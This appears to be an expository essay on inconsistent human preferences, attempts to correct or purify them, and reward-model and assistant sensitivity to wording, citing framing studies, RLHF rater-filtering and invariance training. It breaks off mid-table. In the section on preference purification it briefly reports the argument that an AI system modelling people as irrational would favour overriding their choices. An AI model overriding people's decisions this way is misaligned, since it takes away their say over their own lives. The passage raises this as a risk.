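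Such a code helps a person rank flats in one town, but it misleads her when she moves from a cheap town to an expensive one and has to decide how much a flat is worth in money, or when a jeweller surrounds a plain watch with plainer ones. The watch itself is no better, though there is a good reason it looks better, much as a room looks dark to someone coming in from the sun.

### Difficult sums and the fear of risk

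If it is hard to work out what an option is worth, some choices that seem to reflect people's tastes may instead reflect that difficulty. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this idea on attitudes to risk. He showed people sets of 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. The lottery version paid the contents of one box opened at random. The "mirror" version paid the average of all the boxes, $22.50 for certain. The mirror involves no risk, so anyone who values it at another amount has made an error.

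In the main version, 184 people valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors. With the lotteries, they showed the fourfold pattern, one of the main findings behind prospect theory. People overvalue unlikely gains and undervalue likely ones, and do the reverse with losses. But the pattern was 97 percent as strong with the mirrors. Apparent loss aversion was 80 percent as strong with the mirrors, although nobody could lose anything in the relevant choices. People whose valuations deviated more from the average payoff with lotteries also tended to deviate more with mirrors (correlation 0.68). Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a preference about risk is a response to complexity, meaning the effort or difficulty of working out a value. Easier arithmetic made little difference, so he suspects that the effort lies in setting up the problem.

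A related idea is cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about whether her own choice is the best one. According to Oprea, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber argued in 2023 that people in doubt shade their answers towards some default, and that this can produce the fourfold pattern. Suppose someone gives 70 percent of the weight to her own calculation and the rest to a default of $12.50. She values a 90 percent chance of winning $25 at $19.50 instead of $22.50, and a 10 percent chance at $5.50 instead of $2.50. If her calculations are unreliable, this may be a sensible way to answer, but the shading doesn't show how much she likes risk. In Oprea's data, people who doubted their choices more showed the fourfold pattern more strongly, with both lotteries and mirrors.

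### Did people understand the boxes?

The blog Data Colada objected in 2025 that many of Oprea's participants were confused. Across all his experiments, 75 percent made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median person valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance, came from 21 percent of participants, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies. Careless answers alone could also create the fourfold pattern. A random answer is usually too high for the 10 percent mirror, whose correct value is near the bottom of the price list, and too low for the 90 percent mirror, whose correct value is near the top.

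Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replied that the comprehension questions were meant to teach participants, and that errors fell sharply as participants worked through them. Even among those who made no errors, the mean valuation of mirrors deviated in the direction prospect theory predicts, and about 75 percent of individual deviations were in that direction. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors also remained. These facts show that there were many valuation errors that the median doesn't reflect, but they don't rule out carelessness. Random answers would mostly deviate in the same direction, and someone who is careless with lotteries is probably careless with mirrors too.

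Bernheim and colleagues tested the explanation with more than 4,000 people. In each task, a person chose between a sure amount and a gamble for $30. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's average payoff in half the tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about the average would choose the sure amount half the time. In the riskless version, the second option paid that average for certain, but people had to calculate the amount.

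| Version of the experiment | Chose the sure amount over a gamble | Chose the plainly stated amount when there was no risk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 76% | 64% |
| People first wrote down what each option paid | 74% | 55% |
| A format like Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| The same format, stressing that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |

The last two rows count only the first set of tasks that each person did. Once people understood that there was no risk, they nearly stopped behaving as if there were, while their caution about real gambles hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that many people had mistaken the riskless tasks for gambles. People in the last row still chose the smaller sum in 27 percent of the riskless tasks, so complexity still caused errors, but those errors no longer looked much like caution.

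This weakens Oprea's case considerably, but it doesn't show that people's caution about real gambles reflects what they want. Writing down the payoffs was a check on understanding, and it missed about a quarter of the plain errors in the riskless tasks. It may well have missed errors about gambles too, which are harder to evaluate.

People's own doubts are also a poor guide to whether they have made a mistake. When people chose between a gamble and a safer option, they were more confident if they had taken the safer one. If low confidence were a sign of error, the error would be taking risks, the opposite of what the mirrors suggested. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 people why they had been less than fully confident. For choices involving risk, only 22 percent of the answers gave the top rating to a reason implying that the choice might be improved, such as having misunderstood the options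 or used a crude shortcut. In half the cases, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option was risky. Someone who bets on a horse may be unsure whether it will win but quite sure that she wanted to bet. When the researchers asked more precisely about the best decision, the 22 percent rose to 38 percent.

### Can a cost of attention excuse anything?

A theorist who is free to assume that attention takes any amount of effort can make any choice look optimal. If Herb's choices among Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen form a cycle, she can say that thinking about Fiat is unusually tiring when Volkswagen is on the list. This is close to the emptiness problem, except that she adjusts the assumed effort instead of splitting the outcomes.

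Matějka and McKay avoid the difficulty by fixing the form of the cost in advance. They admit that their results "depend crucially" on this form, and they defend it by the analogy with yes-or-no questions. The form has testable consequences. For instance, suppose the commuter could also cycle, but a puncture made cycling slower today. The ratio between her chances of taking the bus and the train should not change, as long as her expectations beforehand were the same. Matějka and McKay note that Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean have collected the kind of laboratory data needed for such a test.

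With this cost, rational inattention does not explain the disease problem on its own. The cost depends on how much a person's uncertainty falls, not on the words she reads. If she has the same beliefs about the programmes under "saved" and "die", and can learn the same things about them, she should choose the same way. To explain the switch, a theorist must also assume that the wording makes some facts harder to work out, for example that a reader told about 200 survivors has to make an effort to think of the 400 dead.

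That is a plausible addition, but it needs evidence of its own. Bhui and colleagues list three goals that theorists of efficient coding commonly assume the mind pursues: transmitting as much information as possible, minimising errors in estimating values, or earning the largest reward. They report that comparison with remembered examples fits people's paid choices better than codes designed for accuracy or reward. Such results test particular theories, but if defenders can always propose another goal, the claim that people are doing their best becomes hard to refute.

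Raising the stakes is a more direct test, because it should make people pay more attention. When Oprea gave students five times the usual incentives, the fourfold pattern shrank for both lotteries and mirrors. But the students also had more training and were probably better at mathematics, so the money may not have been the reason. Another test is to remove the effort. Druckman and Kühberger in effect did this when they gave people both numbers in the disease problem, and the framing effect disappeared, but Mandel's "at least" reading explains their results equally well. If someone sees both numbers, understands them as exact and still switches, the effort of subtracting 200 from 600 can't justify the switch.

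## What goes wrong when inconsistent choices are corrected for people?

Correcting a person's inconsistent choices can give her something she never wanted, because the choices alone don't show which one was a mistake, or whether either was. If a man switches programmes in the disease problem, an adviser must decide which of his two choices to change before correcting him. Economists who correct choices usually assume that people have consistent preferences beneath their errors, and some researchers who clean up human judgments before training AI systems on them assume the same.

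### The inner rational agent

Economists call this kind of correction preference purification. The analyst treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, and assumes that this is what the person wants. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. They object that nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons, or why its reasoning would always produce a consistent ranking of the options.

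One of their examples is a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but we can't tell from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Energy bills are an easier case. Some customers pay more than they need to for the same electricity because the tariffs are complicated, and an analyst can safely assume that they would rather pay less.

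Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They give him a twin, SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but never lacks information, attention, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what cake would do for his pleasure and fruit for his health. If these facts don't settle which is better for him, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. Joe's choice could then still depend on the display even if he had none of his limitations. Like the tenant who can't rank two flats, Joe may have no hidden preference for an adviser to find.

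The problem is more serious when a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001 using the patient's earlier answers to survey questions about risky treatments. If the answers are inconsistent, the doctor fits prospect theory to them, then removes the loss aversion and the uneven weighting of probabilities. Infante and colleagues ask what error this corrects. A person who makes the Allais choices acts as if a 1 percent chance of winning nothing were larger than it is, but would say it was 1 percent if asked. They accept that a doctor may need to make a patient's answers consistent in order to use them, and call this regularisation. Their only condition is that the doctor does not claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

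In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) defends a more cautious version of purification. If Joe is generally concerned about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, Hausman thinks we can conclude that fruit serves what matters most to him, without imagining an agent inside him. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that Joe's regret also depends on context. In front of the mirror he regrets the cake, but if he had been hungry in the cafeteria and too short of money to buy it, he might have regretted the fruit. Asking him which moment shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is.

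Infante and colleagues show only that a hidden preference may not exist, not that it never does. If Joe regretted the cake even while hungry, and hardly ever regretted the fruit, Hausman's conclusion would be reasonable. A later paper, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that purification doesn't need an inner agent if rationality means having attitudes that fit together rather than reasoning in a certain way. This avoids the psychological objection, but there is usually more than one way to make someone's attitudes fit together.

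### Two opposite explanations of the same choices

Suppose a man chooses the sure programme when the disease problem uses the word "saved" and the gamble when it uses "die". We can describe each choice as the sum of what he wants and the effect of the word, and he takes the sure programme if the total is positive.

| | What he wants | Effect of "saved" | Effect of "die" | Total with "saved" | Total with "die" |
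|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants the sure programme, but talk of deaths makes him reckless | +1 | 0 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| He wants the gamble, but talk of survivors makes him timid | −1 | +2 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Both explanations fit all his choices and always predict the same ones, so repeating the problem wouldn't show which is right. But an adviser who believed the first would give him the sure programme every time, and one who believed the second would give him the gamble. A third explanation is that he has no bias and wants different things under the two descriptions.

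Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents her goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the result:

p(R) = behaviour

Any behaviour is consistent with any goals, given a suitable planner, meaning a way of turning goals into actions. If a planner p and goals R fit what a person does, so do the opposite goals, −R, and −p, a planner that works against its goals whenever p would serve them. A chess player who usually wins may want to win and be good at chess, or she may want to lose and be bad at it. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so observing her for longer can't show which is true.

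When two explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and find that this doesn't help either. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length. Two of the simplest explanations are that a person wants exactly what she does, and that she wants nothing and just happens to behave that way. They argue, less formally, that any sensible account of human goals and biases is more complicated than these, because it must include the strength of each bias in each situation.

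The observer therefore needs normative assumptions, about what people want or what counts as reasoning well. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree, as they would about the energy bills. So an observer can still hope to work out what someone wants, but whoever corrects her choices is relying on a judgment that her behaviour can't confirm.

Seeing how a person reasons can help show what she wants. In one of their examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. A record of how she reached her decision would let someone tell which is true, if they could interpret it correctly.

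Experiments can also help, if the observer can assume what the person wants. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options that either succeed or fail. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, but the user mistakes 40 percent of its failures for successes. He then perceives a success rate of 70 percent and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 70 percent of the time. An observer who sees only their choices can't tell the two users apart.

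Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. The observer can make the option the user trusts fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on it, while a strongly biased one will explain the failures away and carry on. But the test works only if both users want successes. It can reveal a distorted belief, such as a patient's faith in a useless remedy, but it wouldn't show whether a patient who refuses surgery is mistaken about the operation or cares more about being at home.

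An AI system that acts on a wrong answer can do more harm than one that only records it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a system has settled on what a person wants and models her as less than fully rational, it will predict better results from overriding her choices than from leaving them to her. They admit that their framework does not account for the value of deciding for oneself.

### Removing inconsistent raters

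Many language models learn from human judgments. People compare or rate a model's answers, developers train a reward model to predict those judgments, and they then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the judgments do not express a preference at all. They distinguish four kinds of response, with examples from PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated answers from many language models:

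- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
- People make up a constructed preference on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or from careless reading. One rater gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that only repeated the question.
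- A genuine preference reflects the person's values, though she may not have settled it yet. Someone gave 63 and 85 to an answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's two ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. They based these classifications on the content and the scores, so they couldn't distinguish a rater who had reconsidered their view of Kanye between the two ratings from one who had merely noticed something different.

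Ghafouri and colleagues then turned to PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system would be. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of the requests. They also say that filtering raised the average rating by over 13 points out of 100, but this figure comes from a gap of 13.19 points between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

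Some of the removed ratings were surely worthless. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. But the filter also makes the remaining judgments stricter, because inconsistent raters tended to see less harm. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the inconsistency is systematic. The pattern may partly reflect the scale, since someone who uses the middle of it can easily give ratings 15 points apart, but someone who rates every request between 90 and 100 cannot.

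A filter like this can remove people who notice real differences. Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar requests and judged that in four of them, one request was more harmful than the other. They still called a person "marginally inconsistent" if she rated the more harmful request 16 to 30 points higher, and 65 percent of the ratings of these four pairs fell into that group. A rater who knows enough about reactors to see a large difference between two requests that look alike would do badly on such a measure.

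People who change their minds for good reasons can also be mistaken for careless ones. The Cornell students who corrected their retirement choices would look unreliable to anyone who compared their first answers with their last. Knowing people's backgrounds does little to separate the two groups, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. They would exclude non-attitudes but keep constructed preferences and interpret them with caution. They leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

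A developer correcting inconsistent choices could easily mistake a stable taste for noise when there is little data on each person. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used ratings of 29,347 answers in PRISM and found stable differences in how much people rewarded certain features, especially length. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. But most people had only about six conversations, too few to estimate such tastes well.

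### Giving suspect judgments less weight

Instead of discarding people, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, reduce the influence of individual judgments. Reward models usually assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability:

logistic(β × (score of A − score of B))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. Developers normally use the same β for every judgment. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that a particular judgment reflects a cognitive bias, and then set:

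β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. A judgment with a D of 0.2 gets a β of nearly 1, one with a D of 0.4 gets 0.5, and one with a D of 0.5 gets about 0.05. A judgment with a β near 0 has almost no effect on the reward model, so the method nearly deletes any judgment that the language model flags as suspicious.

The researchers tested the method on questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. They simulated biased judgments rather than collecting them from people, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Their language model answered 42.4 percent of the questions correctly before training, about 1.7 percent after training with a fixed β, and 67.6 percent after training with the adjusted β. The method also did not treat people as biased when they reasoned well about a tricky question, because it checked for bias in the answer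 they chose and not just in the situation.

This is an impressive result for questions that have correct answers, such as the Linda problem. In that problem, people read about a politically active woman and often think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues could also use the correct answers to check the language model that did the judging. Compared with a fixed β, their method added over 80 percentage points to the share of correct answers for kinds of bias that the model detected with more than 85 percent accuracy. For kinds it detected with less than 55 percent accuracy, the gain was at most 1 point.

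Nobody could make the same check on matters of taste. If a patient prefers bold advice before a diagnosis and cautious advice after it, a language model might attribute the change to loss aversion, and there would be no answer key to check that explanation against. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret judgments only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good reply for the Linda problem, but psychologists have studied loss aversion for decades without agreeing on whether it is a mistake.

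### Counting both errors

The effect of correcting inconsistent choices depends heavily on why people made them. In an invented example, a health service is training an AI adviser on patients' preferences between pieces of advice. In each of two clinics, 1,000 patients have changed their preference from one occasion to the next. Some changed only because the wording did, and would disown the change. Others had a reason they would stand by, such as a new diagnosis. In both clinics, a filter removes 80 percent of the first kind of change and, by mistake, 30 percent of the second.

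| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that patients would disown | 600 | 200 |
| – removed by the filter | 480 | 160 |
| – kept by mistake | 120 | 40 |
| Changes that patients would stand by | 400 | 800 |
| – kept by the filter | 280 | 560 |
| – removed by mistake | 120 | 240 |
| Share the filter gets right | 76% | 72% |

The filter is about equally accurate in the two clinics. Without it, the service would keep 600 artifacts in clinic A and 200 in clinic B. The filter reduces total errors to 240 in clinic A but raises them to 280 in clinic B. If removing a change that a patient endorses does twice as much harm as keeping an artifact, the filter still reduces harm in clinic A, from 600 to 360, but raises it in clinic B, from 200 to 520. The filter is worth using in clinic A if a wrongful removal is less than four times as bad as keeping an artifact, and in clinic B only if it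 is less than two-thirds as bad.

Bernheim and colleagues think that wrongly flagging a good choice is generally a worse error than missing a mistake. If an analyst uses several tests, one may catch a mistake that another missed, but no later test will restore a good choice already thrown out. They add that overruling a choice someone made freely should require strong evidence. In clinic B, wrongly removing good choices also makes the error harder to detect, because the remaining data contain fewer patients whose answers would reveal it. The adviser never learns that a diagnosis changes what many patients want, so it gives the newly ill the advice that suited them when they were well.

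The health service doesn't know the figures in the table, but it could estimate the most important one by asking a sample of the patients whose answers the filter flagged. If it showed 50 of these patients in each clinic both of their answers, about 40 in clinic A and 20 in clinic B would disown the change. Some patients might disown a change just to look consistent, as people sometimes do in revision experiments, so the service should treat these numbers as upper estimates of how many changes were artifacts.

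## Which differences should reward models and AI assistants ignore?

Reward models and AI assistants should ignore a difference between two inputs if it gives no good reason for a different score or different advice. For example, a patient's allergy often justifies different advice, but a missing comma almost never does. Developers can change which judgments a model learns from by filtering out inconsistent raters, but they can also train the model to treat certain inputs alike. To do that, they have to decide in advance which differences don't matter, and the model then applies their decision to everyone who uses it.

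### Choosing what to ignore

An invariance is a set of changes to an input that should leave the output, or its score, unchanged. If R(x, y) is the score a reward model gives to response y to prompt x, then:

R(changed x, changed y) = R(x, y) for every change in the set

Description invariance applies the same idea to people, and it covers every change of wording that doesn't change the facts. Developers can't train a model on a principle that general, so they need a list of changes or a program that generates them. Whoever writes the list or program makes a value judgment about what matters.

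In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote descriptions of difficult decisions in ways meant to preserve the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate". Rewrites that stressed different values changed the decisions of three small language models in 36 to 47 percent of cases, compared with 18 to 22 percent for plain paraphrases. But a moderator deciding whether to remove the post may well count its harmfulness as one of the facts. If so, a model that decides differently after the rewrite is responding to the loss of that information.

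Developers also can't rely on standard text-similarity measures to decide which differences a model should ignore. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) points out that such measures may rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as very similar.

### Penalising different scores for a paraphrase

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested reward models on 28 kinds of change, including typos, extra spaces around punctuation and paraphrases. Each test item had a prompt with a better and a worse response, and a model passed if it still scored the better one higher after the change. A model could therefore lower both scores and still pass, which matters because some changes, such as wrapping the responses in quotation marks, make both slightly worse.

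In the original mathematics items, the correct response always had its answer in a box and the wrong one always had it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, the models' accuracy fell from over 95 percent to as low as 73 percent. The models had apparently learned to reward the boxed format as well as correct mathematics.

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to have a language model paraphrase each response in the training data, then train the reward model to minimise:

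(score of response − human rating)² + α × (score of response − score of paraphrase)²

The first part is ordinary training. The second penalises the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently, weighted by α, which is set to 10. Suppose people rated a response 8. A model that gives the response 8 and its paraphrase 5 incurs a penalty of 10 × 9 = 90, while a model that gives both of them 7 incurs a penalty of 1. So when a model can't get everything right, training favours small errors over inconsistent scores.

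The table shows how often each model ranked the two responses correctly.

| Type of item | Ordinary model, original items | Ordinary model, changed items | Penalised model, original items | Penalised model, changed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

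The penalty made the model steadier on every type of item, even though it had trained only on paraphrases and most of the test changes were of other kinds. It also lowered accuracy on the original items by 2 to 6 points. On safety items, the penalised model was less accurate than the ordinary one even on the changed versions. Wu and colleagues also used both models to select responses from a language model, and a language-model judge preferred the penalised model's selections in up to 59 percent of cases.

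The method depends on the paraphrases being faithful. Nobody rates them separately, so the formula pushes each one's score towards that of the original. If the paraphrasing model dropped the "not" from "do not take amoxicillin if you are allergic to penicillin", the reward model would learn to score the dangerous version as highly as the safe one.

Reward models for robots have the same weakness. They take a recording of a robot and score its progress towards a goal described in words. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 recordings and about nine wordings of the goal for each. In one case, a model gave the same recording 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 out of 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

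The hardest rewrites described the desired result instead of the action, or the reverse. With these, three general-purpose models scored more than half of the recordings as a failure under one wording and a success under another. A single rewording reversed the verdict less often, 26 percent of the time for the worst model. Two smaller models trained to score robots gave contradictory verdicts on only 9 and 11 percent of recordings, and their scores were closer to people's. So learning to recognize progress may improve consistency more than general ability does.

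### How steady is an assistant's advice?

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents FrameBench-HPS, the closest test to the disease problem, built from 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, a person is considering a treatment their doctor recommended for a chronic condition. One version gives the treatment a 60 percent chance of leading to a positive health outcome, and another gives a 40 percent chance that it will not. The assistant must answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

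Across seven models, the recommendation changed in 32.4 percent of cases, ranging from 22 percent for Qwen3-VL to 63 percent for GPT-4o-mini. In 92 percent of the changes, the wording about failure moved the advice one step towards "no", either from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no". Only 0.63 percent of cases were reversals between "yes" and "no". Newer models have replaced several of the seven, so these rates may not hold for current assistants.

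In a smaller test with three models and more conversational prompts, the recommendation changed with the wording in 34.2 percent of cases. When Zhang and colleagues restated the odds in a standard form that gave both the chance of success and the chance of failure, the rate fell to 6.7 percent, about the same as when the models received identical wording twice. Telling the models to ignore the wording helped less, and the rate fell only to 22.8 percent.

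Giving both figures also removed the framing effect in Druckman's and Kühberger's experiments with people. This remedy is attractive because nobody has to decide which of the two original recommendations was right. But it doesn't make the advice good, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and most of their scenarios give too little information about the person's values to determine the best advice.

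*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found less sensitivity to wording. It gave eight models the results of clinical trials and asked positive or negative questions about them, such as whether a treatment was safe or whether it was dangerous. Answers to the positive and negative versions agreed about the direction of the evidence 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for two answers to the same positive question. Most of the disagreement was therefore random, although the gap grew in longer conversations where the user kept pressing a view. Wording may affect what a model recommends more than how it reads the evidence, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

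How steady a model is can also depend on the kind of change. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording the instructions hardly changed GPT-5's answers, with an agreement of 0.947, where 1 is perfect. In FrameBench-HPS, GPT-5 changed its recommendation in a third of cases.

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) asked nine open models many versions of each question about a legal, financial or medical case. For a dispute in the category "courts", the versions included "Is this a courts question?", "Is this a consumer question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" The right answer depends on the "not", so a model that ignored every small change would do badly. No model answered every yes-or-no version correctly for even one case. A perfect score was unlikely, though, because there were about 60 versions per case and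 the models averaged only 52 to 61 percent, not far above guessing.

On multiple-choice questions, the models chose correctly 55 to 62 percent of the time when the question was neutral, 70 to 90 percent when it suggested the right answer, and 48 to 62 percent when it suggested a wrong one. A user who suggests a wrong answer is therefore less likely to get the right one than a user who suggests none, at least for most of these models.

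### Added sentences and different tasks

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, kept the question the same and added a sentence before it. Five models had to choose "he" or "she" for a mechanic who told a customer that the repair was done. The added sentence called the customer's car "his" or "her" car, which reveals nothing about the mechanic's gender. It still shifted the models' choices considerably, usually towards the customer's gender. Four of the five models tended to follow common stereotypes about occupations without the added sentence, but this tendency mostly disappeared when it was included.

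Repetition of the customer's pronoun did not fully explain the models' choices. In 19 to 52 percent of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, the choices still depended on context after the researchers allowed for the context's overall effect on each answer. Neither pronoun is wrong for a mechanic of unknown gender, so a changed choice is not in itself an error. Kumar and colleagues also had no human comparison group, and people might pick up the customer's pronoun too. The result matters most to developers who test for bias with isolated sentences, because it suggests that their findings may not carry over to real conversations.

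The task a model is performing can affect its choices more than the wording does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. From these choices they worked out trade-offs, such as how many lives in one region a model treated as equal to one life in another. The median shift in these trade-offs between tasks was a factor of 2.47. A video script should sound different from a news article, but the difference in format doesn't justify valuing lives differently.

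### Ignoring a detail only when it is irrelevant

An assistant that ignored everything personal about its users would often be useless. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore tried to train a model for selective invariance, which means ignoring a person's race or gender when it is irrelevant and using it when it isn't. They made 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether someone was black or white, or female or male, and gave each pair one of three labels.

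| Label | Pairs | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Cooking instructions | Give both people the same content in the same tone |
| Dependent | 379 | A list of notable female or male filmmakers | Use the detail |
| Agnostic | 466 | Advice before a blind date | Either is acceptable |

A pair counts as dependent if, for example, the detail changes a health or risk assessment, or the answer has to name different people. A language model assigned the labels following a policy the researchers developed with domain experts. Demir and colleagues describe the labels as "contestable normative claims".

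Their training method starts from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes several answers to each prompt and learns to favour the ones that score higher. The method can't simply add a penalty whenever the answers to one prompt in an invariant pair score higher than the answers to the other, because scores for different prompts are not on a common scale. Reward models learn from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, so only the difference between those two scores matters in training.

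Suppose two answers score 5 and 7 when a woman asks a question, and the same two answers score 9 and 11 when a man asks it. The difference is 2 in both cases, so the reward model predicts the same preference between the answers for both prompts. Someone comparing the averages, 6 and 10, could wrongly conclude that the man received much better answers.

Demir and colleagues found a small shift of this kind in a real reward model, which scored identical answers about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt described the person as white or male. This shift does no harm in ordinary training, which compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. But answers also scored slightly higher under the prompt they had been written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. Ordinary training therefore rewards the model for tailoring its answers to race and gender even when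 the answers shouldn't depend on them.

Their best method avoids the problem by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt:

1. The model writes several answers to the woman's prompt and several to the man's.
2. A simple program rewrites the man's answers to refer to a woman, changing words like "he" and "his" and leaving the rest alone.
3. The reward model scores both sets as answers to the woman's prompt, and the gap is the difference between the two averages.
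4. The same steps in reverse give a gap under the man's prompt.

The training then tries to reduce:

½ × (gap under the woman's prompt)² + ½ × (gap under the man's prompt)²

If the reward model adds 4 points to everything under the man's prompt, the 4 points cancel, because both sets of answers receive them. In the example above, both gaps are zero, as they should be. If the man's answers are better, the penalty pushes his scores down and hers up. Making his answers worse would reduce the penalty just as well, so the ordinary reward for good answers has to prevent that. Equal averages also don't guarantee equal advice, since a model could tell her to rest and him to exercise, and both answers could score 7.

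### Results on both kinds of pair

Demir and colleagues first trained a small model on invariant pairs alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning made its answers more helpful but also made them differ more by race and gender. Three language models rated whether the substance, the tone and the assumed ability of the person would stay the same for the other group, and whether the answer avoided unnecessary remarks about race or gender. Ordinary training lowered all four ratings. The matching method kept them highest overall and was about as helpful, but the differences between groups still grew during training.

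A stricter method, which made the model's word-by-word predictions similar for the two prompts, did well on multiple-choice tests of bias but poorly in free writing. A white user and a Black user each asked a model trained this way how to reach a savings goal, and neither asked about race. The model told the white user that race had no bearing on the goal, but told the Black user to look to Black-led institutions, churches and mentors.

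The researchers then trained the model on invariant and dependent pairs together, along with some agnostic pairs, whose prompts mentioned nobody's race or gender. They applied the matching penalty only to the invariant pairs. On dependent pairs, the quality ratings stayed close to where they started, while ordinary training lowered them. The model also used relevant details about as much as it did after ordinary training. On agnostic pairs, judges rated its answers higher under both the invariant-pair and dependent-pair standards.

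The model did not learn the boundary perfectly. On multiple-choice questions where race or gender should make a difference, it answered fewer correctly than the ordinary model. In a separate test of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, the gap between groups was as large as after ordinary training. The ratings are also uncertain, since each judge saw one answer at a time and had to imagine the prompt with the detail swapped. Agreement between the judges, after correcting for chance, was only 0.26 to 0.39 out of 1.

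### One medical question, changed four ways

Suppose a patient tells an assistant that her doctor has recommended amoxicillin for a lingering infection. She writes that it has a 60 percent chance of clearing the infection and asks whether to start it. The table shows how four changes to her message should affect the answer.

| Change | Example | Should the advice change? | Should the tone change? |
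|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | She leaves out the question mark | No | No |
| Gain or loss wording | She writes that it has a 40 percent chance of failing | No | No |
| Worry | She adds that she is frightened of taking it | Not because of the fear alone | Yes |
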